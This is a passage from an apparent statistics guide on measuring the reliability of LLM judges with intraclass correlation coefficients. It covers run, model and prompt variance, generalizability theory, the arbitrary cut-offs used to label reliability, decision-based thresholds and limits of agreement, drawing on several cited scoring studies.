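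$$\text{ICC(C,1)} = \frac{2.23}{2.23 + 0.5 + \frac{0.3}{r}}$$

| Runs per model | 1 | 2 | 4 | Endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, ICC(C,1) | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Absolute agreement, ICC(A,1) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Averaging repeated runs of each model can raise the consistency coefficient from 0.74 to at most 0.82, because the lasting differences between models remain. Absolute agreement barely changes, because averaging doesn't remove Model C's leniency either. With three requests per item, a researcher would get a consistency coefficient of 0.79 by averaging three runs of one model, but 0.89 by averaging one run of each model. Two runs of each model on each item are enough to estimate both parts of the residual, although more runs make the estimates more precise.

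### Twelve models, 977 essays and three runs

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used this design with twelve models from four companies. Each model scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each on a scale from 0 to 1000. The table combines two pairs of components, so that an essay's topic counts as part of the essay.

| Source | Variance | Share |
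|---|---|---|
| Essays | 14,552 | 60.1% |
| Models | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Model-by-essay differences | 3,716 | 15.4% |
| Runs | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Two-thirds of the residual variance is lasting and one-third is random, much as in the invented example. The components imply that averaging each model's scores over unlimited runs would raise ICC(C,1) from its single-run value of 0.72 to 0.80, and ICC(A,1) from 0.60 to 0.65, so most of the disagreement would remain.

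A model effect belongs to a particular version of a model, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see a steep drop in scores that had nothing to do with its students. Older versions can also become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the middle of Sunkavalli's study. A researcher who wants to repeat a measurement later therefore needs either the same version or a set of essays to score again with the new one.

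### A model's agreement with itself

Some studies run one model repeatedly and report an ICC with the runs as columns. The formula may be the same as for an ICC between models, but the result means something different. A model's peculiar view of an item is present in all of its runs, so it counts as a difference between items and goes into the numerator:

$$\text{ICC over runs} = \frac{2.23 + 0.5}{2.23 + 0.5 + 0.3} = 0.90 \qquad\qquad \text{ICC(C,1) over models} = \frac{2.23}{2.23 + 0.5 + 0.3} = 0.74$$

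The 0.90 shows that a model's scores are repeatable, but it is no evidence that a different model would give similar ones. The two coefficients have the same denominator, so dividing 0.74 by 0.90 leaves 2.23 / 2.73, or 0.82, which is the ceiling that endless repetition would reach. A reader who has both coefficients for the same items can therefore calculate the ceiling without the mean squares. For the ENEM essays, the ICC over runs is 0.91, and 0.72 / 0.91 gives the 0.80 above.

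The gap between the two kinds of agreement also appears in *On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026), in which Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Qwen repeatedly scored students' written answers. Each model agreed almost perfectly with itself at every temperature setting, but the models agreed only moderately with one another. The paper treats agreement within a model as an upper limit for agreement between models. This limit holds on average, as the formulas show, but an erratic grader can agree better with a steady grader than with itself, because then only one of the two scores is erratic. This happened with the three human graders of medical students' answers in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*. One grader had an ICC of 0.98 with their own earlier grades and the other two had 0.85 to 0.90, while the ICC between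 each pair of graders was 0.90 to 0.92.

Repeatable scores can be inaccurate. In the five-model study, accuracy was strongly associated with agreement between models, but not with a model's agreement with itself. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports kappas of 0.89 to 0.97 between repeated calls to the same model, but only 0.56 to 0.75 between models and human raters. The calls were so alike that combining them brought little benefit. The twelve models that scored the ENEM essays show the same pattern, with correlations of only 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores. Those scores came from websites that correct practice essays, so errors by the human markers may explain some of the shortfall.

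### When repeated runs disagree

Models are less consistent when they judge the output of other models. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on several such tasks. When the models decided whether a summary was faithful to its source, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. The values were lower when the models chose the better of two conversations. Qwen 3, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of the pairs.

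*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used many more repetitions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two answers to each of 29 questions on a scale from 1 to 10, scoring every answer fifty times. The ICC over runs was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both models' scores, 44.7% of the variance was within questions, and Yagubyan attributes all of it to chance in how the models generate their responses.

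That attribution is probably too strong. Based on the two coefficients, run-to-run variation made up 42% of the variance for one model and 23% for the other, and a combined share should lie between these figures. The 44.7% must therefore include something else, such as differences between the two models or between the two answers to a question. The standard deviation within questions was only about 0.6 points. The coefficients are modest partly because nearly all the answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, which left little variance between items.

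Chance mattered more when the same models had to choose the better answer. On average, 13.6% of the fifty verdicts on a question went against the majority. A single verdict matched that majority 87% of the time, and it took eleven verdicts to reach 95%. About half of the questions had almost no verdicts against the majority, so a researcher could save many requests by repeating only the doubtful questions.

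### Agents that answer the same question 64 times

*Agents* are LLM systems that work through a task in several steps, often with tools such as web search, and runs can diverge at every step. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had most of their agents answer each question 64 times. The questions came from the benchmarks GAIA, which requires reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. Each of the agents' own answers received a 1 if correct and a 0 if wrong, and a one-way ICC measured how much of the variation in these scores came from differences between the questions.

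| Agent with web search | Questions | Correct | ICC over runs | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GAIA, hardest level | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | GAIA, hardest level | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

On GAIA, two runs on the same question were about twice as likely to differ for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o. The last column gives this chance, which for results of 0 and 1 is twice the variance within questions, calculated from the variances published by Mustahsan and colleagues. They read the GAIA results as showing that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more capable, but GPT-4o was more consistent, because it nearly always failed. Its ICC was low because its failure rate varied so little between questions. On FRAMES, GPT-5 had the lower ICC and was also less consistent. The ICC over runs cannot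 rank agents by consistency unless the variance within questions is reported with it.

Mustahsan and colleagues also leave out the subtraction used in the analysis of variance. They estimate the item variance as the variance of the question means, which includes half of the run variance with two runs and a sixty-fourth of it with 64. The estimated ICC is therefore too high when there are few runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, it falls from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. The missing subtraction alone would produce a fall from about 0.48 to 0.30. Mustahsan and colleagues instead explain the fall as regression to the mean, and recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning because the coefficient settles around those numbers. With the subtraction, even two runs would give roughly the right value on average, though the estimate would be imprecise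 if there were few questions.

### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should be identical. Identical runs do not by themselves show that the score is reliable.

Suppose a model at an ordinary temperature gives an essay a 7 in 40% of runs, a 6 in 35% and a 5 in 25%, for an average of 6.15. At temperature zero it might return a 7 every time, but the 7 would be no better justified than before. In the analysis of variance, the run variance would be zero, and the gap of 0.85 between the 7 and the average at the ordinary temperature would look like a lasting model-by-item difference.

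Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this "fixed randomness". The term best fits a fixed random seed, which makes the computer repeat the same random draw. At temperature zero there is no draw, but the model still produces only one chain of tokens. If it reasons before it gives a score, that chain may not end in the score it would give most often. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three models pick the best of five answers 100 times, at a temperature of 0.25. Agreement between the three ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 across the repetitions. Half of the values lay between 0.40 and 0.47, so the extremes were rare, but a researcher who ran only one repetition could not have known whether its result was extreme.

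Haldar and Hockenmaier tested whether switching off the random draws brings models closer to human labels. The figures are balanced accuracies, which give faithful and unfaithful summaries equal weight:

| Model | Single run, average | No random draws | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

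The fixed answers were about as good as those from an ordinary single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that switching off sampling hurts performance, but the differences from a single run are no larger than the variation between runs. A majority of three runs was more clearly better, by 1.2 to 2.5 points in every case, and a researcher who fixes the answer gives up this gain.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical runs. In Yagubyan's experiment, it reduced the average share of verdicts against the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation likely has technical causes, such as small rounding differences that depend on how a server groups its requests. For the models that scored the ENEM essays, temperature zero removed between 38% and 100% of the run variance. It changed their average scores by no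 more than 9 points out of 1000, so it had almost no effect on differences in leniency.

### The wording of the prompt

Researchers who run a model repeatedly normally use the same prompt each time, so the repeated runs don't show whether a different wording would change the scores. *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures*, a preprint on which jobs AI agents could do, tested this. GPT-4.1-mini scored 100 job tasks from 0 to 5 on five dimensions, first with the original prompt and then with a reworded one. Each score was the majority of three runs at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little random variation.

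| Dimension | ICC(A,1) between wordings | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Feasibility on a screen | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Dependence on digital systems | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Division into steps | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Judgement | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The preprint attributes the low value for judgement to the ambiguity of the concept. This is plausible, because it is easier to say whether roofing requires a body than how much judgement it requires. But the two prompts also differ slightly in meaning. In the original, a task gets the top score if it needs minimal judgement and has "clear, verifiable success criteria", while the reworded version requires "clear-cut rules". Repairing a machine meets the first standard better than the second, because anyone can check whether the machine runs, but there is no clear-cut rule for finding the fault.

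The size of the changes also explains only part of the differences in ICC. Scores for dependence on digital systems changed almost as much as those for judgement, yet their ICC was 0.85. Scores for division into steps changed less, but their ICC was only 0.74. The tasks must have differed more from one another in their use of digital systems, so changes of a similar size lowered the ICC less.

The ICC between the two wordings was 0.918 for the average of the five dimensions. Three models given the same prompt reached 0.913 on a different sample of 220 tasks, so rewording the prompt changed the scores about as much as replacing the model did. *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* uses a small and a large model as "raters", each with different prompt styles and temperatures. Here too, much of the apparent agreement between raters is agreement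 between settings. The large model's settings agreed with one another at 0.77 to 0.91, more closely than the small model's did.

Yagubyan found that a second prompt template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each majority came from only 20 runs and several questions were close to a tie.

### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory* extends the analysis of variance to any number of such sources. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out for psychological tests in a 1972 book. Each condition that could have been different is a *facet*, such as the model, the wording, the temperature or the run. A *generalizability study* varies the facets and estimates a variance for each one and for their combinations. A *decision study* then uses these variances to predict how precise another design would be. The earlier calculation for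 two, four or infinitely many runs was a small decision study. The ordinary ICC is the case with one facet, the rater.

The theory also explains the effect of holding a facet constant. If all three models in the worked example received the same prompt, and its wording raised or lowered an item's score in all of them, this effect would be included in the item variance, which is 2.23. Suppose it accounted for 0.3 of that. For a researcher who might use both a different model and a different wording, the consistency coefficient would then be 1.93 / 3.03, or 0.64, although the coefficient calculated from the table of scores would still be 0.74.

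Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the theory to LLMs. Often the quantity of interest is the mean over all items, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are safe. With *N* items, *V* wordings, *M* models and *R* runs, and leaving out the terms for temperature, the variance of that mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×model}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording×model}}}{VM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVMR}$$

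More runs reduce only the last term. More items reduce every term that contains *N*, but not the wording terms. A study with one prompt and a million items would therefore have a very narrow confidence interval around a result that another prompt might shift. The formula has no term for each model's average level, because Messing treats the models as fixed and reports sensitivity to the model separately.

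In Messing's main example, three models judged whether 141 replies to hazardous requests were safe. Each model judged every reply eight times at each combination of five wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 judgements. Model-by-item differences accounted for 44% of the variance, while wording and temperature accounted for less than 5% each. The models agreed fairly well on how many replies were safe but disagreed about which ones. Using three wordings and three models instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost.

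The small share for wording is consistent with the job-task results, because Claude wrote the five versions as close paraphrases of one instruction. Prompts by different researchers would probably vary more, and Messing describes the estimate as a lower bound. The results also depend on which models are compared. When Messing repeated the analysis on a smaller scale with three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the share of model-by-item differences rose to 61%, so weaker models were not the source of the disagreement.

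Variance shares can depend heavily on which conditions a study includes. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, collected 12,933 LLM answers about 20 brands in eight languages and had a separate program rate how positive they were. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance, but only 5.1% when the English answers were excluded. English had 591 of the 668 negative ratings. Of the eight languages, however, only English appeared in the documented data used to adapt the rating program to sentiment. The English answers may have been more negative, or the program may have been better at detecting negative remarks in English, and the variance shares fit both explanations.

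## The labels from poor to excellent

Many studies attach a word such as "moderate" or "excellent" to an ICC. These words come from published cut-offs, which differ considerably. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) puts the boundaries at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Cicchetti (1994) puts them at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75. A third scheme divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands.

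| Label | Koo and Li | Cicchetti | Five equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | below 0.5 | below 0.40 | below 0.2 |
| Fair | – | 0.40–0.59 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Moderate | 0.5–0.75 | – | 0.4–0.6 |
| Good | 0.75–0.9 | 0.60–0.74 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Excellent | above 0.9 | 0.75 and above | 0.8 and above |

The same value can therefore be called moderate, good or excellent. In *Utilization of large language models in decision-making for sustainability in radiology* (2025), Palm, Leutz-Schmidt and colleagues had three radiologists rate the advice of four chatbots. They used the equal bands and reported an ICC of 0.702 as "good". The same ICC is moderate by Koo and Li's cut-offs, and it would be excellent by the scale in *Validation of the extended Nordic Musculoskeletal Questionnaire among healthcare professionals in Singapore*, where excellent starts at 0.7.

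Some papers also confuse the schemes. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* attributes Cicchetti's cut-offs to Koo and Li, then reports a coefficient of 0.751 as "good". That label is correct by Koo and Li's actual cut-offs, but 0.751 is "excellent" by the ones printed in the paper.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch (1977) introduced the equal bands in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* so that they could name ranges of kappa, the chance-corrected coefficient for categories, when discussing one example. Two neurologists had sorted patient records into certain, probable, possible and doubtful cases of multiple sclerosis. They chose the same category for 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 48% of 69 patients in New Orleans. The kappas were about 0.21 and 0.30, which both fall in the "fair" band.

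Landis and Koch call their divisions of kappa "clearly arbitrary", though useful as benchmarks for the example in their paper. Their two highest labels were "substantial" and "almost perfect", which later users replaced with "good" and "excellent" when they applied the list to the ICC. Landis and Koch note that kappa is directly analogous to the ICC, which gives some basis for applying the list to both, but the cut-offs are just as arbitrary for the ICC.

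Cicchetti presents his cut-offs as rules of thumb for clinicians choosing a psychological test, and draws on his own experience of developing such tests. *Choice of Agreement Statistics* (Cicchetti, 2017) applies the same cut-offs to ICC(2,1) without deriving them. Koo and Li cite a textbook for theirs and say that there are "no standard values" for acceptable reliability. They suggest their labels for studies with at least 30 varied subjects and at least three raters. Neither they nor Landis and Koch consider the consequences of a wrong score.

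Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, explains that some of the schemes are lenient because they were meant for questionnaires that the same people fill in twice. People's moods and symptoms can change between the two occasions, so some of the disagreement may be real change rather than a fault in the questionnaire. This allowance makes no sense for LLMs that score the same essay, because the essay doesn't change between models. On this point, at least, Koo and Li's stricter cut-offs are more suitable than Cicchetti's.

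Matheson also reports an older recommendation from psychological testing that depends on how researchers use the scores. It sets a minimum of 0.7 for basic research and 0.9 for important decisions based on individual scores, with 0.95 as the adequate level for such decisions. The argument for the high standard is the size of the remaining error:

$$\text{standard error} = \text{standard deviation of the scores} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{ICC}}$$

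With an ICC of 0.9, the standard error is still 0.32 standard deviations. This recommendation comes closer than the others to deriving a cut-off from the consequences of error, but it doesn't establish how much harm an error of that size would do.

### An "excellent" 0.80 and a "moderate" 0.67

Labels become even less informative when they describe different versions of the coefficient. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 160 abstracts from a research meeting at a children's hospital. The models rated seven qualities from 1 to 5, and the composite score was the mean of the seven ratings. Liu and colleagues report the composite's ICC of 0.80 as excellent, but it lies exactly on the boundary between "good" and "excellent" in the equal bands they use.

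The 0.80 is an average-score coefficient, ICC(A,3). Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for a single model gives

$$\rho = \frac{\rho_k}{k - (k-1)\rho_k} = \frac{0.80}{3 - 2 \times 0.80} = 0.57$$

The table applies the same conversion to all the published values and labels both columns with the study's own cut-offs.

| Quality | Mean of three models | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.87, excellent | 0.69, good |
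| Composite | 0.80, excellent | 0.57, moderate |
| Overall impression | 0.79, good | 0.56, moderate |
| Impact | 0.76, good | 0.51, moderate |
| Potential for engagement | 0.74, good | 0.49, moderate |
| Applicability | 0.69, good | 0.43, moderate |
| Clarity | 0.65, good | 0.38, fair |
| Objective | 0.59, moderate | 0.32, fair |

The first column suits a conference that sends every abstract to all three models and uses the mean. But Liu and colleagues also conclude that the three models apply standards "consistently and similarly to each other", and they advise conference committees to select a model carefully. Both points concern individual models, so the second column applies, and half of its values are poor by Koo and Li's cut-offs.

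The human reviewers agreed even less. Two of the fourteen reviewers scored each abstract, and the average-score coefficients for pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 depending on the quality being rated, which corresponds to 0.08 to 0.38 for a single reviewer. Replacing one model with another would therefore change the scores less than replacing one reviewer with another, although the reviewers often had to judge abstracts outside their own field.

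*Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm for neurophysiological research* (Kurry, Delichte and colleagues, 2026) used the single-model version from the start. In this study of creative writing, 60 students had five minutes to write a letter to a professor explaining why a paper was late. The story had to include hieroglyphics, a spaceship and a maze, in that order. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each story for originality, coherence and elaboration, for a total between 3 and 15. ICC(A,1) for the total was 0.67. Kurry and colleagues call this moderate, without saying whose cut-offs they use, and conclude that the two models are not fully interchangeable.

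Single models thus agreed more closely about the stories (0.67) than about the abstracts (0.57), yet the published labels are "moderate" for the stories and "excellent" for the abstracts. Kurry and colleagues then averaged the two models' scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that average has a reliability of 0.80, the same figure that Liu and colleagues call excellent.

### Judging the interval

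Koo and Li recommend applying the labels to the 95% confidence interval instead of the estimate. Another sample of items could easily put the estimate on the other side of a cut-off. In one of their examples, three raters measure 30 subjects and the ICC is 0.932, with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965. The estimate alone would be labelled excellent, but Koo and Li would report the reliability as "good" to "excellent". They would call it simply excellent only if the whole interval were above 0.9, as with 0.92 to 0.99.

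Basing the label on the lower limit of the interval is a much stricter standard than it may seem. With 30 items and three raters, the consistency coefficient has to be about 0.94 for the lower limit to pass 0.9, and about 0.85 for it to pass 0.75. Scoring more items can therefore help a researcher get a better label, which seems fair because more items provide better evidence.

The interval for the 60 stories runs from 0.51 to 0.79, which is "moderate" to "good" by Koo and Li's cut-offs and "fair" to "excellent" by Cicchetti's. The study's one-word label does not show this range, although Kurry and colleagues print the interval next to it.

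The problem is worse in the comparison with people. Two human raters scored 30 of the stories, and the ICC between the models and the mean human rating was 0.50, again described as moderate. Its interval runs from 0.18 to 0.73, so the true value could be poor under all three schemes or near the top of Koo and Li's moderate band. The two "moderate" results are also different kinds of coefficient, since 0.67 measures absolute agreement and 0.50 measures consistency.

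### Arguments for and against fixed labels

Fixed labels do have advantages. They give readers who have never calculated an ICC a rough idea of the result, and they make studies that use the same list easier to compare. Landis and Koch introduced their labels to keep their terms consistent. A fixed standard also makes it harder for researchers to choose a threshold after seeing their result, such as settling on 0.6 after obtaining 0.62.

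But that protection depends on choosing the list before seeing the results. Several lists have been published, so a researcher who chooses afterward can usually find one that gives a more flattering label. If a paper doesn't name its list or explain the choice, readers can't tell whether this happened.

The strongest argument against fixed labels is that the same coefficient can be more than enough for one purpose and far too low for another. In an example that Cicchetti's 2017 paper uses to make a different point, one clinician gives ten people scores from 96 to 105, and a second scores each of them exactly three points lower. ICC(A,1) is 0.67, or "good" by Cicchetti's cut-offs. Anyone who wants to rank the ten people can use either clinician's scores, because the order is identical. But if people need a score of 100 to qualify for a service, six qualify with the first clinician and only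 three with the second.

Some researchers already adjust the standard to the purpose. *Psychometric validation and meaningful change thresholds of the Skindex-10 questionnaire* cites 0.90 as the standard for analysing individual patients and 0.80 for groups. *Reliability of the test of gross motor development* accepts an ICC of 0.6 for screening children's movement skills. For LLM judges, Unell and colleagues describe a "pre-specified deployment threshold" that a judge must exceed before anyone uses it. A threshold that researchers write down in advance protects against changing the standard later just as well as a published label does, and they can choose it to fit the decision.

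### Setting a cut-off from the decision

A useful starting point is how often two models would reach different conclusions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two models put a randomly chosen pair of items in opposite orders with a probability of

$$d = \frac{\arccos(\text{ICC})}{\pi}$$

where the ICC is the consistency version and the angle is in radians. Without any agreement the result is 50%, as with a coin toss, and with perfect agreement it is zero. When ICC(A,1) takes the place of ICC(C,1), the formula gives the probability that two models disagree about whether an item passes, if the pass mark is equal to the average score.

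| ICC | Standard error, in standard deviations | Chance that two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.77 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 33% |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 23% |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 5% |

Nothing special happens at 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. Disagreement falls steadily as the coefficient rises, and even with an ICC of 0.90, two models would give different verdicts on one item in seven. Reversing the formula turns a tolerable rate of disagreement into a cut-off:

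$$\text{required ICC} = \cos(\pi d)$$

**Ranking.** Suppose a conference wants to accept the better half of its abstracts. The organisers may not mind if two models order a quarter of all pairs differently, because many of those pairs will be nearly tied. By the formula, they then need a consistency coefficient of 0.71. If they want to give a prize to the best abstract, near-ties matter a great deal, so the organisers would need a higher coefficient or a second round with human judges.

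Much lower coefficients can be enough for comparing groups, such as students who did and did not use an AI tutor. If the same model scores all the essays, its leniency affects both groups equally, and most of the remaining error cancels out over many essays. To estimate the difference as precisely as with perfectly reliable scores, a researcher needs 1/ICC(C,1) times as many essays. If 200 essays would be enough with perfect scores and 400 are available, the lowest acceptable ICC(C,1) is 200/400, or 0.5, which is the bottom of Koo and Li's moderate band.

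This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to the groups. If the model overrates fluent writing and the tutor makes students more fluent, the measured difference between the groups will include that error, however many essays are scored. Scoring more essays also won't remove the model's leniency, which matters if the researcher wants an absolute level, such as the share of students who write well enough for university. In that case, the researcher should compare the model variance with the precision the study needs.

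When a model gives verdicts on single items, the cost of an error can determine the cut-off directly. Suppose a school uses one model to pass or fail essays, with the pass mark at the average score. Having a teacher check an essay costs €5, and a verdict that another model would have reversed costs €50 on average in complaints and regrading. If the check prevents that cost, checking every essay is worthwhile once the models disagree on more than 10% of them, so the school can skip the checks only if ICC(A,1) is at least 0.95. If a reversed verdict costs €25, the tolerable rate is 20% and the cut-off falls to 0.81. These figures cover only errors that another model would reveal, not errors the models share.

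For a numerical grade, the school could start from the largest acceptable error instead. If the scores have a standard deviation *s* and 95% of them should lie within *m* points of the average that many models would give, then

$$\text{required ICC(A,1)} = 1 - \left(\frac{m}{1.96\,s}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 15 points, a margin of 10 points requires an ICC of 0.88, and a margin of 5 points requires 0.97. For the students' stories, the average of the two models had a standard deviation of 2.1 and a reliability of about 0.80, so the margin is roughly two points in either direction. The average scores ranged only from 4.5 to 12.5, so they are a poor measure of any one student's creativity. Kurry and colleagues want the task mainly for studying brain activity during creative work, and do not propose using the scores to assess individual students.

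The position of the pass mark also matters. Suppose that ICC(A,1) is 0.75 and the pass mark is one standard deviation below the average, so that each model fails about 16% of the essays. Two models would disagree on 14% of all essays, compared with 23% when the pass mark was at the average. But each model would pass 43% of the essays that the other fails. If failing a student wrongly is the most serious mistake, the school should base its cut-off on the 43%.

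## How the items and the rating scale change the coefficient

The ICC is the item variance as a share of the total variance, so it falls when the items resemble one another, even if the models' errors stay the same size. A school can therefore meet its ICC cut-off with one set of essays and miss it with another whose essays are more alike.

Suppose that the residual variance is always 1. Essays from the whole school might have an item variance of 4, essays from one class an item variance of 1, and essays by the best students in that class an item variance of 0.25. The consistency coefficients are then

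$$\frac{4}{4+1} = 0.80 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1+1} = 0.50 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.25}{0.25+1} = 0.20$$

By Koo and Li's labels, the same models would have good, moderate and poor reliability.

Weir (2005), in *Quantifying Test-Retest Reliability Using the Intraclass Correlation Coefficient and the SEM*, quotes a textbook by Streiner and Norman: "There is literally no such thing as the reliability of a test, unqualified." In Weir's example, two groups of eight people test on two days how heavy a weight they can squat. Both groups show exactly the same changes from one day to the next, but the first-day results have a standard deviation of 33 in the first group and only 8 in the second. ICC(C,1) is 0.95 for the first group and 0.54 for the second, whose members are more alike.

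It is therefore a mistake to compare coefficients from different item sets directly. If the residual variance is the same in both sets, a researcher can convert one coefficient into the other, using the variance *V* of a single model's scores in each set:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{new}} = 1 - (1 - \text{ICC}_{\text{old}})\,\frac{V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{new}}}$$

For the whole school, *V* is 4 + 1 = 5, and for the single class it is 2. The formula converts the coefficient of 0.80 to 1 − 0.20 × 5/2 = 0.50, as before. The condition may not hold, because average essays may be harder for models to score than terrible ones.

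Adding a few extreme items can raise the coefficient substantially. For example, 90 essays by the best students might have an ICC of 0.20, with an item variance of 0.25 and an error variance of 1. Including ten nearly blank essays that score 5 points lower on average adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 2.25 to the item variance, bringing it to 2.5. If the error variance stays at 1, the ICC rises to 2.5 / 3.5, or 0.71, although the models are no better at telling the original 90 essays apart.

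Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, describe a real sample of this kind. A study of ultrasound estimates of babies' weight included far more small babies than usual, so the birthweights had a standard deviation of 1,050 grams, compared with 560 grams in an unselected British sample. A method with a typical error of 280 grams would have a reliability of 0.80 for ordinary births and 0.93 for this sample. Bland and Altman think such samples are often desirable because they show how two methods differ over the full range. But a coefficient from such a sample doesn't apply to ordinary births, just as a coefficient calculated with blank essays included doesn't apply to a class in which everyone writes something.

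AgreeStat warns that similar subjects can make a high ICC impossible even when the raters agree. A reader who takes 0.20 to mean that the models' scores are far apart can therefore be wrong. The low value is still appropriate for a teacher who wants to rank the best students, because it correctly reflects that their essays differ by less than the models' errors.

### Measuring disagreement in points

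The standard error from the previous section, usually called the *standard error of measurement*, is in the units of the scale. When calculated with the consistency coefficient, it equals the square root of the residual variance.

*Limits of agreement* describe the gap between two raters' scores. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, take the mean difference across items, plus and minus about two standard deviations of the differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within these limits. With a residual variance of 1 for each model, the differences have a variance of 2. For two models with the same average score, the limits are therefore ±1.96 × √2, or about ±2.8 points.

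| Item variance | Standard deviation of one model's scores | ICC(C,1) | Standard error of measurement | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.24 | 0.80 | 1.0 | ±2.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.0 | ±2.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.20 | 1.0 | ±2.8 |

The last two columns are the same in every row because the models' errors are the same. They also show that models with "good" reliability can still disagree widely. On a scale from 1 to 10, two models could easily differ by 2 points on an essay from the first set. If one model scored a point higher on average, the limits would move to −1.8 and +3.8.

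Bland and Altman's example compares two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out. The readings of 17 people ranged from under 200 to over 650 litres per minute, and the correlation between the meters was 0.94. But the limits of agreement were −80 and +76 litres per minute, which Bland and Altman call unacceptable for clinical purposes. The correlation was only 0.88 for people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those above. They point out that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in each part of the range than over the whole range.

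When the level of the scores matters, the standard error should include the models' differences in leniency. *Reliability of mobility measures in older medical patients with cognitive impairment* makes the equivalent adjustment for repeated tests, adding the variance between the two occasions to the error variance before taking the square root. In the worked example of three models and five items, the residual variance is 0.80 and the model variance is 1.80, so including the model variance raises the standard error from 0.89 to 1.61 points.

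Limits of agreement in their original form apply only to pairs, and AgreeStat notes that eight raters would require 28 separate comparisons. Christensen, Borgbjerg and colleagues (2020), in *On Jones et al.’s method for extending Bland-Altman plots*, instead calculate how far a single rater is likely to be from the mean of all *k* raters:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}\,(\text{model variance} + \text{residual variance})}$$

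For the three models this is ±1.96 × √(⅔ × 2.60), or ±2.6 points. The earlier method that Christensen and colleagues revised left out the differences between the raters' average scores and would have given only ±1.8 points.

AgreeStat recommends limits of agreement mainly for a first look at the data, with an ICC as the final result, partly because the limits can be too narrow when raters differ in how they treat particular items. The limits are still useful because an ICC doesn't show how many points apart two scores are likely to be. The ICC is needed too, since a one-point error that may be harmless among very different essays can be serious among similar ones. If a study reports both, along with the standard deviation of the scores, readers can judge whether the result applies to their own items.

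### Scores bunched at one end of the scale

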